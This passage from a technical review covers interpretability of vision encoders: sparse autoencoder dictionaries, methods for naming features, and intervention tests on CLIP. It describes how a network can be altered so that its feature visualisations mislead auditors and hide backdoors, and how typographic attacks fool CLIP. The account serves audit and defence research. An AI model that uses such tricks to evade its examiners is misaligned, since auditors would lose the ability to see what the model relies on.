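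Adding features to a dictionary does not always bring its directions closer to those a classifier uses. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared each class direction of a trained classifier with the most similar direction in the dictionary. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the average similarity was 0.17 whether an ordinary TopK SAE had 512 features or 32,000. For a vision transformer, it rose from 0.13 to 0.29 over the same range.

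The best value of K is even less settled. A small K keeps each token's description short but may force unrelated patterns into one feature, while a large K weakens the pressure to find recurring patterns. Joseph and colleagues found that SAEs without a fixed limit used more than 500 features per patch on a CLIP model, compared with 12 to 74 per token for a small language model. When they limited the number to 64 or 128, some features were still polysemantic, so they suggest that vision models may need higher values. Yet *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports preserving more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2 with 8 features per token. The CLIP model's patches are 32 by 32 pixels, five times the area of DINOv2's, so each can contain more. The training targets also differ, so the results do not conflict, but a K that suits one encoder may not suit another.

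Most of these studies train the SAE on ImageNet, whose photographs tend to centre on a single object. *From Activation to Intervention* also uses separate collections of bird and car photographs. To examine a medical encoder, an examiner would probably need to train the SAE on medical images, since nothing in training pushes an SAE to learn a direction for a pattern that never appears in its data.

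Olson and colleagues tested how well ImageNet features carry over to other images by training classifiers on them instead of on DINOv2's original representation. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.8% on a set of difficult photographs, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons. Features learned from photographs may miss patterns that matter in art, but that can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy on pencil sketches rose slightly.

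The amount of data differs even more than the dictionary size. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) passed almost 17 billion DINOv2 tokens through the SAE, counting repeats, whereas *From Activation to Intervention* used 100 million. Ro and colleagues took only four random patches from each image. Neighbouring patches often look alike, so sampling a few from many images gives more variety for the same number of patches.

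Researchers must also decide which tokens to train SAEs on. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trained SAEs on only the register tokens of DINOv2, or only the patches with unusually large values. These SAEs reconstructed their inputs less accurately than SAEs trained on all tokens.

SAE variants differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. The standard version sets negative scores to zero and adds the penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the loss, giving ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature values. Researchers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error, and the penalty also lowers the values of useful features. A gated SAE avoids lowering them by computing separately which features are active and how strongly.

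TopK fixes the number of active features directly, but it gives a patch of empty sky as many as a patch of a crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the n × K largest scores across a batch of n tokens, so complex patches can use more features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recalculates BatchTopK's cutoff for every test batch, so whether a feature counts as active can depend on which other images are in the batch. JumpReLU avoids this problem by learning a threshold for each feature.

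Fel and colleagues compared SAE variants on DINOv2 at the same sparsity and measured an R² of 83.9% for the standard SAE, 89.5% for TopK and 89.9% for JumpReLU. Olson and colleagues found that the variant made little difference to classification. The choice of variant probably matters less than K or the training data, except that the standard SAE was more consistent between runs.

### Why two runs give different dictionaries

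An SAE starts from random weights, and many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same tokens about equally well. If the images contain many red cars, one run may learn separate features for "red" and "car", while another may learn a single feature for "red car". The combined feature saves space by taking up only one of the K places. Some differences between runs, such as the order of the features, are harmless. But if a feature for printed text appears in one run and not in the next, an examiner cannot be sure whether the encoder or the SAE is responsible.

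Fel and colleagues measure the problem by pairing each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity between partners is as high as possible. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from order. TopK SAEs trained on the same DINOv2 tokens with different random starts scored 0.54, and the standard SAE scored 0.71. Fel and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that about half the features appear in both dictionaries and the rest are new, but it could also mean that most features have a partial match and few have an exact one.

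The Archetypal SAE addresses this problem by restricting where a feature's direction can point. In an ordinary SAE, a direction can point anywhere, including where no real token lies. In an Archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real tokens, D = WA, where the rows of D are the directions, the rows of A are the tokens, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. With hundreds of millions of tokens, W would be too large to be practical, so the method first groups the tokens into 32,000 clusters and replaces A with the cluster centres C. A relaxed version, D = WC + Λ, lets the directions move slightly beyond these averages by adding a small correction Λ, whose size is limited by a constant δ.

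On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the stability score from 0.54 to 0.93 while R² stayed almost the same, at 89.3%. Fel and colleagues also ran a test where the right answer was known, using collages of four objects, such as different gems. They gave each SAE exactly as many features as there were kinds of object and checked whether each kind had a feature that identified it. On DINOv2, the relaxed version averaged 94% accuracy and TopK averaged 81%.

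The collage test is good evidence that the restriction helps, although real images don't come with a known number of features. The stability score is a little harder to interpret because W starts with the same values in every run in the published pseudocode, which would make the dictionaries more alike whatever the data. The directions in the archetypal dictionary also overlap more than those in TopK, with a coherence score of 0.97 against 0.73, so they are further from the nearly independent directions that the linear representation hypothesis assumes.

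A more fundamental limit, noted in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that minimising reconstruction error cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Suppose every scan from one hospital has both a printed mark and unusually high contrast. The SAE may then learn one feature for both, and repeated training runs could all produce that same feature. Telling the two apart would require scans that have one without the other.

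### One dictionary for several models

Even with stable dictionaries, feature 812 of a DINO model has no connection with feature 812 of CLIP, because each SAE numbers its features independently. An examiner who wants to know whether both models respond to logos must search both dictionaries. Universal SAEs avoid this by training one set of features for several vision models. According to *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025), each training step picks one model at random and encodes its representation of an image as feature values. A separate decoder for each model then approximates that model's representation from these values.

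Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues object that nothing forces the models to use the same features for the same image. Their own method, SPARC, adds the models' scores together before choosing which features to keep:

I = TopK(Σ_s h^s, k)

Here h^s contains the scores from model s, and I is the list of chosen features. Each model keeps its own values for the features in I, with negative values set to zero. The loss measures the error in reconstructing each model's representation from its own values and from another model's values. If the decoder can reconstruct DINO's representation from CLIP's values, the shared features probably carry similar information in both models.

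SPARC was tested on DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, with 8,192 shared features. On the paper's measure of how well the features' concepts agree, where 1 is complete overlap, SPARC scored 0.80 and a Universal SAE scored 0.22. With SPARC, 84% of features were active in all three encoders and the rest in none. With the Universal SAE, 45% were active in all three, and about half were active in one or two.

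This comparison favours SPARC in two ways. Universal SAEs were designed for vision models, not for a mixture of images and text, and SPARC's rule for choosing features nearly guarantees that each one is active in every model or in none. The rule could also hide a difference that matters for safety. If CLIP responds strongly to a logo and DINO hardly does, the logo feature can still count as shared, so an examiner has to compare its strength in each model, not just its presence.

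### A dictionary for DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (October 2025) contains the most detailed account of the features an SAE extracts from an encoder trained without labels. Fel and colleagues trained an archetypal SAE on the last layer of the Base-size DINOv2 with four register tokens, using 1.4 million ImageNet images, and put its 32,000 features in an online viewer.

Researchers trained linear classifiers and other linear readouts on DINOv2 to find out which features particular tasks rely on. If the tokens are approximately ZD, where Z holds the feature values and D the directions, a readout with weights W gives approximately ZDWᵀ. The matrix DWᵀ gives each feature's weight in each output, and multiplying that weight by the feature's average value gives its importance. Classifying images used a large part of the dictionary, while outlining objects and estimating depth used smaller groups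 of features with more similar directions.

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. They disappear when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors. To confirm this, the researchers covered random parts of the images thousands of times and recorded how the feature's value changed. Covering the animal changed it most, even though the feature was active on other patches.

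The masking experiment shows that the classifier does not recognise rabbits by the grass around them, though an examiner who looked only at the map of such a feature could easily report this as a Clever Hans effect. Fel and colleagues describe the features as a kind of learned logic, "not the object, but the object exists". Another possible explanation is that attention spreads information about the animal across the image, and the SAE separates the background tokens that received it from the animal's own tokens.

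Ro and colleagues found a related effect in CLIP. They cropped each image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch, and compared where each feature was active on the patches that both crops contained. Some features stayed active on the same patches, while others moved to different ones. Maps of the features that moved are a poor guide to what is visible at the highlighted spot.

The 50 DINOv2 features that mattered most for outlining objects were all active along contours. These contours ranged from animal ears to the sides of towers, but the features' directions formed a tight cluster. This fits DINOv2's good performance on segmentation, since a readout needs little training if the features already mark the boundaries.

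To study depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways, including blurring them, suppressing shadows and distorting perspective, and recorded which features changed. The features most relevant to depth fell into three groups. One responded to perspective cues such as converging lines, another to shadows and gradual changes in light, and the third to transitions between sharp and blurred or detailed and smooth areas. All three are well-known cues for judging distance with one eye. Many features responded to more than one of them, so the groups are a simplification.

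Hundreds of features were active only on the register tokens, and one was active only on the class token. The register features responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. An examiner who looked only at maps of patches would miss these features, and so might miss cues like the camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

### Regions instead of directions

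Some results did not fit the idea of a few nearly independent directions. Three features, for the left, right and bottom of the image, were active throughout the dataset. Other features came in pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, with almost exactly opposite directions. Overall, the directions overlapped more than random ones would.

The overlap is weak evidence about DINOv2 itself, because the SAE's design also contributes to it. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, requiring directions to be averages of real tokens raised their overlap considerably. Repeating the analysis with an ordinary SAE would help separate the effect of the SAE's design from that of DINOv2.

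Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It starts from archetypes, which are landmark points in the space of representations. A token's position among related archetypes is a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so it always lies inside the region they enclose. A rabbit's ear might lie near "rabbit" among the animals, near "brown" among the colours and near "foreground" among the depths. The token is the sum of these positions:

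x = Σ_i Σ_j z_ij a_ij, where z_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j z_ij = 1 for each group i in use.

Here a_ij is archetype j in group i, and each token uses only a few groups. A concept is then a bounded region near an archetype, whereas in an SAE it is a direction along which a token can move without limit.

The theoretical argument is based on how attention works. Each attention head (one of several that run in parallel) outputs a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, Σ_j α_j v_j, because the attention weights α_j are positive and add up to 1. The layer then adds the outputs of all its heads. For a single attention step, this sum of weighted averages has exactly the hypothesized structure. But the vectors v_j change with every image, whereas the archetypes in the hypothesis must stay fixed. A transformer layer also adds the token's earlier representation and applies a further nonlinear network, so the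 structure may be lost by the end.

Fel and colleagues offer three supporting observations, which they call "compatible evidence, not proof". When they moved in a straight line from one token to another, they soon reached points unlike any real token, whereas a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to the data. This is evidence against representations that fill the space evenly, but a path through real tokens would stay close to the data in almost any curved arrangement.

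They also found that about ten archetypes could reconstruct the tokens of an image more accurately than the SAE. The comparison favors the archetypes, because the researchers fitted them to each image separately, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The result shows that the tokens of one image vary in only a few ways. The archetypes also tended to be active in groups, as the hypothesis predicts, although other kinds of structure could produce such groups too.

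If the hypothesis is right, an SAE feature could still be a useful detector, since tokens near an archetype would tend to score highly along the feature's direction. But the feature's strength would be harder to interpret. Increasing it would make a token more rabbit-like only until the token reached the archetype, and would then push the token outside the range of real tokens. Fel and colleagues suggest this may be why strengthening a feature beyond a certain point often stops working or even backfires.

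The hypothesis also implies that no method can recover the groups of archetypes from one layer's representations alone. For example, adding every point of one shape to every point of another produces a third shape, and a regular hexagon can be made this way from two triangles or from three line segments. Someone who sees only the hexagon cannot tell which shapes produced it. A perfectly stable SAE would not solve this, because it could return the same one of several possible answers every time. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend also using the attention weights and the earlier layers, which record how the model built the representation.

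## Giving the features names

An SAE's features are numbered but not named, so the names have to come from outside the model. Researchers developed most naming methods on single neurons, often in networks trained with labels. The methods also work on SAE features because they need only a value that varies with the image.

### The images that activate a feature most

The simplest method needs only a large collection of images. The examiner runs each image through the encoder and the SAE, reduces the feature's values across the image to one score, and looks for what the few highest-scoring images have in common.

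How the score is computed affects which images rank first. Using the largest value anywhere in the image favours small objects, while using the average favours textures that fill the picture. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, weighting the largest value by 0.3 and the average by 0.7.

A language model can write the feature descriptions. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a procedure that shows a model up to five of the samples that activate a feature most strongly and asks for one short sentence about what activates it. The model then sorts new samples, some that strongly activate the feature and some chosen at random, by whether they fit the sentence. The F1 score of this sorting is a rough measure of confidence in the description.

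A name that is too broad can easily pass the test if the samples are random. If a feature responds only to spaniels and the model describes it as "dogs", all the strongly activating samples will fit the name, and few of the random ones will. Including pictures of terriers would reveal the mistake, because they fit the name but don't activate the feature.

The top images also show only the extreme of a feature's range. Zhou and colleagues generated pictures that activated one DINOv3 feature to different degrees. At low activation, the pictures showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a ball. At high activation, they always contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. An examiner who saw only the strongest examples would name the feature "tennis ball" and might not suspect its involvement when a system mistook an empty lawn for a tennis court.

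The obvious remedy is to look at more of the range by sampling images at several activation strengths between zero and the maximum. This would also show whether weak activations follow the same pattern as strong ones or are mostly noise. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which uses computer models of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys to name those neurons, compares the images that excite a neuron most with those that suppress it most. That method doesn't transfer directly to SAE features, because they are at zero on nearly every patch and so have no informative lower extreme.

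### Images made to activate a feature

A collection of photographs may not contain what a feature responds to most. Feature visualization instead creates an image, starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase s(x) − λR(x), where s(x) is the feature's value for image x, R(x) penalises unnatural-looking pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a feature that detects feathers, the result usually looks like a dense pattern of feathers.

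The picture may have little to do with how the network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by building a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a doughnut when someone visualises it. They started from a network with a feather unit F and a doughnut unit D, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Three more units combine these signals:

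- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

The constant k is very large. For a photograph, E = 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Classification is easy because the visualisation process starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph, and the classifier labelled 99.49% of test images correctly. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of a network called Inception-V1 a false visualisation, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

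A second trick needed no classifier. Visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until an original unit's activation exceeds the highest level that photographs produced. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require someone to alter the network. This threat matters most for outside audits and backdoors, where whoever altered the model has a reason to hide the change. Geirhos and colleagues accept that it may rarely be plausible, so they also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, so a good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through about the first two thirds of the network, the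 activations for photographs of a class were hardly more similar to those for its visualisation than to those for photographs of other classes. The similarity to the visualisation rose only in the last third.

This test can't be applied directly to DINOv3 because it has no class units. An examiner could instead compare a feature's visualisation with the photographs that activate it most, though those photographs may be unrepresentative.

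Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, in general, the images that activate a unit most and least are not enough to predict its response to other images. For every unit in a neural network, there is another with the same two extremes but very different responses in between. Someone who knows only the extremes can't guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between the two values, and can't even reliably tell which extreme the response to a new image is closer to.

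The proof concerns guarantees, so visualisations may still be informative most of the time. It also assumes that the examiner knows nothing else about the unit, but in practice an examiner can record the unit's values for thousands of ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas but not to confirm them, and always combining them with real images. They add that other researchers have shown how to manipulate the choice of real images too.

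### Natural images or strong activation

Zhou and colleagues treat both methods as ways to handle two conflicting aims. Example images should activate the feature strongly enough to reveal something about it, but they should also resemble natural images so that people can interpret them. Increasing the activation tends to produce high-frequency noise, while requiring natural images tends to produce ordinary pictures that have little to do with the feature.

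In their formulation, p is the probability distribution of natural images and q is the distribution from which the examples come. The aim is to find the q closest to p whose average activation reaches a chosen level. Closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))], which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where a higher β gives more weight to images that activate the feature strongly. If two images are equally common and have feature values of 1 and 3, then with β = 1 the second is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to appear among the examples.

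Taking only the top images discards every image below a cutoff, so a small change in the cutoff can change the selection considerably. Optimising a single image is more extreme, because it replaces the whole distribution with one peak, and its penalty R is only a crude substitute for p. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, their weighting stays at least as close to natural images as a cutoff does.

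Their method, EnergyDPS, approximates this weighting with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished picture, calculates how changes to the picture would affect the feature's value, and shifts the picture slightly to increase that value.

EnergyDPS was tested on 100 features that a transcoder (a variant of an SAE) extracted from a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3. It was compared with MACO, which optimises pixels, and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that activate the feature. Four people and two language models rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear).

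| Method | Average activation | Automatic image quality score | Rating by people | Rating by GPT-5.4 | Rating by Gemini | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 96 |

Every rater gave EnergyDPS a higher score, but the margin varied widely. One person gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02, while another gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77. The four raters' published scores average 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS, which differ slightly from the figures in the table. These averages reverse the order of MACO and DiffExplainer, but EnergyDPS still scores highest.

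In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 neurons and 100 transcoder features of the same model. The average rating was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features, and 28% of neurons and 74% of features exceeded the success threshold of 2.5. This supports splitting a representation into features before naming them, although it is a pilot study with a single automated rater. About a quarter of the features still lacked a clear theme.

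These ratings measure whether four pictures have something visible in common, not whether a name based on them would predict the feature's response to a fifth. They also depend on the image generator. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the image quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that even a broad model of natural images may miss evidence that the encoder uses but that doesn't look natural. Traces of JPEG compression, which Stojnić and colleagues found in several encoders, might be an example. A picture generated for a feature that responds to these traces could show an ordinary scene in which they are nearly invisible.

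### Matching features with text

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, was an early automatic way of attaching words to units. It needs images in which people have outlined and named objects, parts, materials and so on. For each unit, the method compares M, the set of pixels where the activation is above a high threshold, with L, the set of pixels annotated with a given concept. The score for that concept is the intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|. If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, "wheel" covers 1,500 and 500 belong to both, the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25. The unit gets the name of the highest-scoring concept if that score is high enough.

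An examiner can check a name taken from annotations directly against them, without relying on a second model. But the vocabulary is fixed, and the cost of annotation keeps it small. If nobody annotated stripes, a unit that responds to stripes may get the name "zebra" or no name.

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2022, replaces the annotations with scores from CLIP, which estimates how well each image in a collection matches each word in a list. The method names each unit with the word whose scores across the images most closely follow the unit's activations. Adding a concept requires only adding a word to the list, but the name depends on how CLIP scores each image.

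SemanticLens, which comes from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, uses only the top images and works as follows:

1. Collect the images that activate a unit most, typically 30, and crop each to the part responsible.
2. Run the crops through a CLIP-type model and average the resulting representations to get one vector for the unit.
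3. Run a list of possible names through the same model's text encoder.
4. Choose the name most similar to the unit's vector, after subtracting the similarity of an empty text.
5. If no name does better than the empty text, leave the unit without one.

The examiner can also start with a word, such as "watermark", and retrieve the units that match it. Dreyer and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and found units that respond to watermarks and other text laid over images. A search for "person" returned one unit for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network used the dark-skin unit to recognise steel drums.

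Their main example was the class "ox". Some names, such as curved horns, fitted what an ox looks like, but others described carts and palm trees. Several important units had no name on the list. In the images for these units, the researchers found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear with oxen in ImageNet.

To test whether these cues affect the output, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures without oxen that contained an Indian person, a palm tree, a cart, or all three. The network's "ox" scores for pictures with one cue were easy to distinguish from its scores for pictures of real oxen (AUC above 0.98). For pictures with all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five guesses more than half the time.

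A search by name can miss relevant units. Dreyer and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on skin lesions to search a skin cancer classifier for units that respond to rulers, sticking plasters and reddish skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. After they removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer, accuracy on images without these cues improved slightly, but adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered accuracy by more than 20%. The search may have named the units it found correctly but missed others that carried the same information. Only retraining the network on images with artificial versions of the cues greatly reduced its sensitivity to them.

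Names from CLIP also reflect its biases. CLIP is sensitive to logos, so it might name a feature after the text on garbage trucks even when the encoder is responding to the trucks. CLIP also groups images by meaning, but features with similar meanings may have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a fish. The concepts are similar, but a network that has to distinguish the two animals may treat them quite separately.

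Averaging can also hide a mixture. If half of a unit's top images show trucks and half show printed text, the average lies between the two and may match neither name well. Dreyer and colleagues detect this by dividing the images into two groups and computing 1 minus the cosine similarity between the groups' combined representations. A high value suggests that the unit is polysemantic, at least as the CLIP-type model represents the images.

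Choosing a model trained on the right kind of image, as in the skin cancer example, reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. An examiner can also name the features with two unrelated models and look more closely where they disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because CLIP-type models learn from similar web captions and may share mistakes.

### Agents that run experiments

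All these methods stop once they have produced a name. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which also tests the name. MAIA is a language model (originally GPT-4V) that writes short programs to run experiments on a neuron. It usually starts with the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most. It forms a hypothesis, generates or edits images to test it, measures the neuron's response and revises the hypothesis. For instance, if the top images show pets wearing bow ties, MAIA can generate an image of a child wearing a bow tie to see whether the pet matters.

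Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons each from DINO, CLIP and a network trained with labels. They compared its descriptions with those from MILAN, an earlier system that only describes the images that activate a neuron most. For a quarter of the neurons, they also compared them with descriptions by human experts using the same tools as MAIA. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. A second copy of GPT-4 then matched each description with the prompts that fitted it best and worst, and an image generator produced the pictures. If a description is good, the neuron should respond strongly to images from the best-fitting prompts and weakly to those from the worst-fitting ones. MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three networks and often about as well as the experts'.

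The test is good at ranking descriptions but weaker at showing that any of them is right. If all three miss what the neuron responds to, the prompts will probably miss it too, and one description will still rank first. Rott Shaham and colleagues also found that MAIA needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images. To limit the bias, MAIA can have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments, but this instance has the same training and may overlook the same things.

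*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA, run with the newer GPT-4o, gave no description for about 30 neurons the first time, so the experiment had to be repeated for them. The open models tested in the paper could not do the job, partly because they failed to write working code. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) was naming SAE features with a shortened version of MAIA's instructions, designed for models that run locally. That makes the method more practical for a hospital that cannot send scans to an outside company. However, the agent must conclude after 25 rounds, so some names may reflect that limit more than the evidence.

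*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, which adds a step in which the agent evaluates its own conclusion and can start again. SAIA did better than versions without this step and found previously unreported cues that CLIP and YOLOv8, an object detector, rely on. Its performance still depends on the image generator, which may draw rare things badly, and on the language model's learned associations. The paper suggests that these associations explain why SAIA did worse on test models with deliberately unusual demographic preferences. An agent that has learned a stereotype may be slow to detect its opposite, which is a serious weakness in an audit for bias. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes evaluations by multimodal assistants as "objective", but SAIA's result suggests that they can be consistently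 biased.

### Features for which there is no word

A feature can lack a name because the right word was missing from the list, as with the palm trees in the ox example. Someone who looks at the images can then supply the word. Other features may respond to something people can see but have no short expression for, such as a particular combination of curve and shading. Still others may respond to something people can't see at all.

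Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that such features exist in DINOv3. For a feature whose images look vaguely like wings, they used a method called DEXTER to search for a prompt in ordinary words that would make an image generator produce an image that activates it. The best result reached an activation of 1.4, whereas methods that did not need ordinary words reached about 15. They conclude that prompts carry too little information to capture many visual features. However, the search was unstable, so a better one might have found a suitable prompt.

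Forcing a short name onto a feature that doesn't fit one does more harm than leaving it unnamed, because readers will assume they know what the feature does. Most naming systems would label the "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2 as grass or background, although these features depend on an animal in another part of the picture. A long description, such as "active away from the animal, but only when there is one", is less convenient than a name, but a user can test it.

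An examiner can also document a feature without describing it in words, by recording its number, images at several activation levels, and the results of any tests. For medical encoders, this raises a privacy problem because the most informative images may be patients' scans. Synthetic images might avoid this problem if the generator does not reproduce scans from its training data.

For transparency, the unnamed features matter as much as the named ones. A list of 500 sensible names could falsely reassure a regulator if the application relies mainly on features that aren't on the list. A more informative report would state what share of the features has no reliable name and how much those features contribute to the application's output. An examiner can measure that contribution without naming the features, by switching them off and observing how the output changes.

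## Checking that a feature affects what the model does

An intervention changes something inside a model, for example by switching a feature off, to see what changes in the output. A feature needs this test even if it has a good name, because the later layers or the application may not use it.

CLIP's reliance on written words is a good test case because researchers have tried most kinds of intervention on it. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's representation with those of captions such as "a photo of an apple" and choosing the most similar caption. If someone sticks a note with the word "iPod" on the apple, CLIP may choose "iPod". Researchers call this a typographic attack, and the logo on the garbage trucks was an accidental version of it. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) lists healthcare and content moderation among the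 uses of CLIP-type models, so the error could matter in practice.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Soon after OpenAI released CLIP, Goh and colleagues (2021) found a likely source of the error. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they described neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. One responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". Written words could also outweigh the rest of a picture. When Goh and colleagues placed the word "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a score of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

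Another neuron responds to things connected with money. According to the technology news site The Decoder, adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activated this neuron, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The neuron may have caused the error, but the dollar signs probably changed the activity of many other neurons as well. To find out whether this one affects the classification, a researcher has to change its activity directly while keeping the picture the same.

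### Three ways to change a component

The component can be a neuron, a feature, an attention head or a connection between two parts of the network. To test whether a particular head makes CLIP mistake the labelled apple for an iPod, an examiner would take these steps:

1. Choose a score for the error, such as the image's similarity to "iPod" minus its similarity to "apple".
2. Switch the head off by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many images.
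3. Replace the head's output with its output for the same photograph without the note. This is called activation patching.
4. Strengthen the head's output, for example by doubling it.
5. After each change, measure the score again, along with accuracy on ordinary photographs and on other tasks that use the encoder.
6. Repeat the test with randomly chosen heads.

If the head encodes the written word, the second and third steps should lower the score and the fourth should raise it. If accuracy on everything else also falls, the examiner may have damaged the encoder.

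Setting a head's output to zero can give misleading results. If the head adds nearly the same vector to the class token for every picture, the later layers learned with that vector present, so removing it may disrupt them even if the head carries no information about text. Replacing the output with the head's average keeps this constant part. Replacing it with the head's output for the photograph without the note is the most precise of these options, because it removes only what the note changed.

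Strengthening a component too much causes a different problem. Transformers rescale each token before most operations. If a token has length 10 and an edit adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the token's original contents to about a tenth of their former size. The output will probably change, but much of the change may come from shrinking the other information. The later layers also never received such tokens during training, so their response is weak evidence of how they handle real photographs.

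In an experiment in *From Activation to Intervention*, researchers edited DINOv3's patch tokens to increase one feature of the class token, used a separate decoder to turn the edited tokens into a picture, and ran that picture through the encoder again. When they followed the gradient, the direction in which the feature should increase fastest, the picture collapsed and the feature's response weakened once the edit exceeded about 1% of the tokens' combined length. Edits built from a sparse autoencoder's directions could be larger and produced a stronger response, possibly because those directions reflect how real tokens vary.

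### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if switching it off or replacing it stops the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour continues even when everything else is switched off or replaced. Both are usually matters of degree and depend on the images and replacement values used in the test.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) measures them with the formula

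F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m(G) is the score of the whole model, m(∅) is the score when every component has a replacement value, and m(C) is the score when only the components in C keep their own values.

Suppose the difference between the scores for "iPod" and "apple" is 10 for the whole model and −2 with everything replaced, a gap of 12. If keeping only three heads and replacing everything else gives a difference of 7, those heads reproduce 9/12, or 75%, of the effect, which is a measure of their sufficiency. If replacing only those three heads leaves a difference of 2, the rest of the model still produces 4/12, or 33%, of the effect. The other two thirds depended on the three heads, which is a measure of their necessity.

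Tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree. If two heads each carry the word independently, switching off either one changes little, so neither is necessary, although each may be sufficient. If the second head only passes on what it receives from the first, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. Testing components one at a time can therefore miss a backup or credit one head with a joint effect, so researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a computation together.

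### The attention heads that carry words

CLIP's larger versions have hundreds of attention heads, so an examiner needs a way to choose which to test. In a vision transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Apart from rescaling, the final representation is therefore a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLP blocks (small networks that process each token separately).

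Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used this property in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). They split CLIP's image representation into contributions from layers, attention heads and image patches. Because CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, they could also describe a head's contributions with text. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) groups this work with methods that show where meanings are located and help researchers choose what to switch off.

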